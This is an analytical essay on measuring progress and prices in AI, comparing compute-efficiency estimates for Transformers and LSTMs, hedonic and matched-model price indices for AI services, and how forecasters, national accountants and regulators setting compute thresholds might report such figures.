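Most of the 63 per cent follows from the exponents in the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. They use an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, and 4.1^0.39 is about 1.7. Larger budgets alone would increase the advantage by about 70 per cent a year, a little more than the published figure, and the advantage would stop growing if budgets did.

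Price statisticians often deal with an outdated base year by chaining. They compare each year with the one before and multiply the results. An AI index could compare each year's method with the previous year's, using current budgets. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the chained index would double in the year developers switched from dense Transformers to mixture-of-experts models, and then stay flat.

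Each comparison would have to be between complete methods. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate techniques, they got a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the techniques together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

Chaining does not remove infinite values. If one year's method passes its predecessor's plateau, the ratio at the new level is infinite for that year, and so is every later value of the chained index. A chain of ratios at the old level stays finite but leaves out what splicing leaves out. An index-maker can avoid both problems by ending the numerical series at the break, stating which ability the older method did not reach, and starting a new series from the new method.

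### Three price indices for AI services

Indices of AI prices differ in what they hold constant from month to month. Zhu's capability-adjusted index is hedonic, meaning that it estimates how price depends on measured qualities and then calculates how the price of a given quality has changed. It fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, compared with 0.07 for matched models.

The hedonic estimate comes from the regression

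log price = constant + β · capability + (an effect for each month).

The month effects form the index. Its change between two months equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. β times the increase in their average capability was 0.58 a year, so the index fell by 0.51 a year.

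New models arrived at prices close to those of the weaker models they overtook, and existing models' prices hardly changed. Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered. Models already on sale changed the index by at most 0.002 in either month. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

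The result also depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that models may have been trained on six of the ten tests that link older and newer models. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated value of extra capability. Across both sets of tests and three ways of handling measurement error, the annual fall ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 log points, or about 29 to 59 per cent. The finding that matched-model indices miss much of the fall is more reliable than any particular estimate of it.

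In a 2026 Bank of Canada staff working paper, Korinek and McKelvey estimate a much faster fall in prices. Their index of US AI production is a research estimate, not an official Bank statistic. To adjust for price, they hold performance tiers fixed, take the price of the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter every week, and combine the monthly changes within tiers. The price per token falls by about 97 per cent a year. After they allow for longer answers, the fall is 94 per cent, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier.

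For training, they assume that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of model performance falls by about two thirds a year. Spending on AI computing in the United States grew by 142 per cent in 2025, from $90 billion to $219 billion. With both adjustments, their measure of AI production grew by more than 2,200 per cent.

| Index | What stays fixed | Price fall per year | How a new ability enters |
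|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The individual model | 7% | In the model's second month, from its current price |
| Zhu, hedonic | Estimated capability | 40% | At once, as more capability |
| Korinek and McKelvey, AI services | The performance tier | 94% | In the tier's second month, from its current price |

The figures of 40 and 94 per cent could both be right, because they cover different models and periods. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier from 2023 to 2025, whereas Zhu uses all models with listed prices and a later period. The lowest prices also fell less steeply in the later period. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year in logarithms, or 37 per cent.

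Korinek and McKelvey nearly eliminate late entry by adding each new tier to the index after only a month. They cite the omission of mobile phones as a precedent for large corrections, yet they splice in every new tier at its current price. The 94 per cent fall they report therefore covers only the price of abilities that buyers could already get, and excludes any gain from the first model to reach a higher tier.

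It may also overstate how much buyers gained as old abilities got cheaper. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes this point about computers. The official index shows that a computer with 2005 features cost three quarters less by 2018, but few people in 2018 still wanted one. Extra speed and power are also worth less to users who already have enough.

### Why hedonic adjustment fails for a quality that did not exist

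A hedonic index can handle a model that has more of a quality than earlier models, because earlier prices show what smaller amounts of that quality cost. They give no information about a quality that no earlier model had. Suppose that no model could repair code last year, every model can this year, and average prices have not changed. The regression fits equally well if code repair is worth nothing and prices are flat, or if code repair doubles a model's value and the price of everything else has halved. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

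The regression can separate the two if some of this year's models still lack the ability. Suppose that models without code repair cost 2.20 dollars per million tokens last year and 2 dollars this year. Models with code repair, which are new this year, cost 6 dollars, or three times as much. The statistician applies the same ratio to last year's price and estimates that a model with code repair would have cost 6.60 dollars then. The fall from 6.60 to 6 dollars is 9 per cent, the same as for models without code repair, so the arrival of code repair has no effect on the index.

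The assigned price of 6.60 dollars estimates what the product would have sold for if it had been on the market, not its reservation price, which might be 50 dollars. Hausman objects to hedonic regression because it uses no data on the quantities people buy, which are needed to estimate a reservation price. He adds that its coefficients mix buyers' preferences with sellers' costs and profit margins, all of which may change from year to year.

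Zhu's single scale avoids the missing coefficient because it counts code repair as extra capability. The regression then always gives an answer, provided that buyers treat one ability as more of another. Zhu also cites the economist Ariel Pakes's result that a hedonic index gives an upper limit for the change in the cost of living. If the index falls by 40 per cent, the true cost of living for these buyers may have fallen further, but the index does not show by how much.

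### Reporting for forecasts, accounts and compute limits

To project efficiency, a forecaster needs the gain at several compute budgets rather than a single annual rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite GATE, a 2025 economic model of AI automation, among the forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency regardless of compute. Their own extrapolations suggest that the gains come mostly from larger budgets. If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow growth in both compute and measured efficiency, and a model that treats the two as independent would miss the slowdown in efficiency.

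The forecaster should therefore name the reference method, give the range of budgets that researchers have tested, and mark anything beyond that range as extrapolation. The forecaster should also record each new ability separately, with the date and training compute of the first model to reach it. These records make it possible to study how often new abilities appear without converting them into a multiple of old ones. Any capability index used alongside them should be reported for more than one value of k, because the choice among three Llama families alone changed the GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiple by a factor of about 30.

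National accountants have to keep prices and quantities consistent with recorded spending. For them, a price index with fixed performance tiers is a reasonable main series, as long as it is labelled as covering existing abilities. An estimate of what buyers gained from new abilities, based on demand or on surveys, can go in a separate experimental series with a range for σ. Feenstra's formula also requires the share of spending that goes to services introduced since the last period. Zhu found no public spending data for the whole period studied, so an agency could help by collecting them.

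Accountants should also separate growth in AI production from growth in what people consume. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that their quality adjustment would add 2 percentage points to US economic growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if it passed fully into final products. They call this an upper bound because the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and businesses may use powerful models for simple tasks.

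Some rules on AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP because models start being able to do some dangerous task at that level. If the compute needed for the task falls sixfold in a year, a developer can train a model that does it with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the limit has to fall to match. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range of 1 to 50 times for this fall, which would put the new limit between 2 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The regulator should publish that range and check it by testing models below the current limit.

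The right reference method is the one developers were using when the regulator set the limit. A regulator who used the gain over LSTMs instead would lower the limit by 39 per cent a year even if developers never changed their Transformers.

This calculation does not work for a dangerous ability that the earlier method could not produce with any amount of compute, because the regulator has no old compute figure to divide. Nor could the regulator anticipate the ability from an efficiency index built from existing abilities. The regulator would have to base the limit on the smallest training run known to have produced the ability, and find that run by testing models for the ability.
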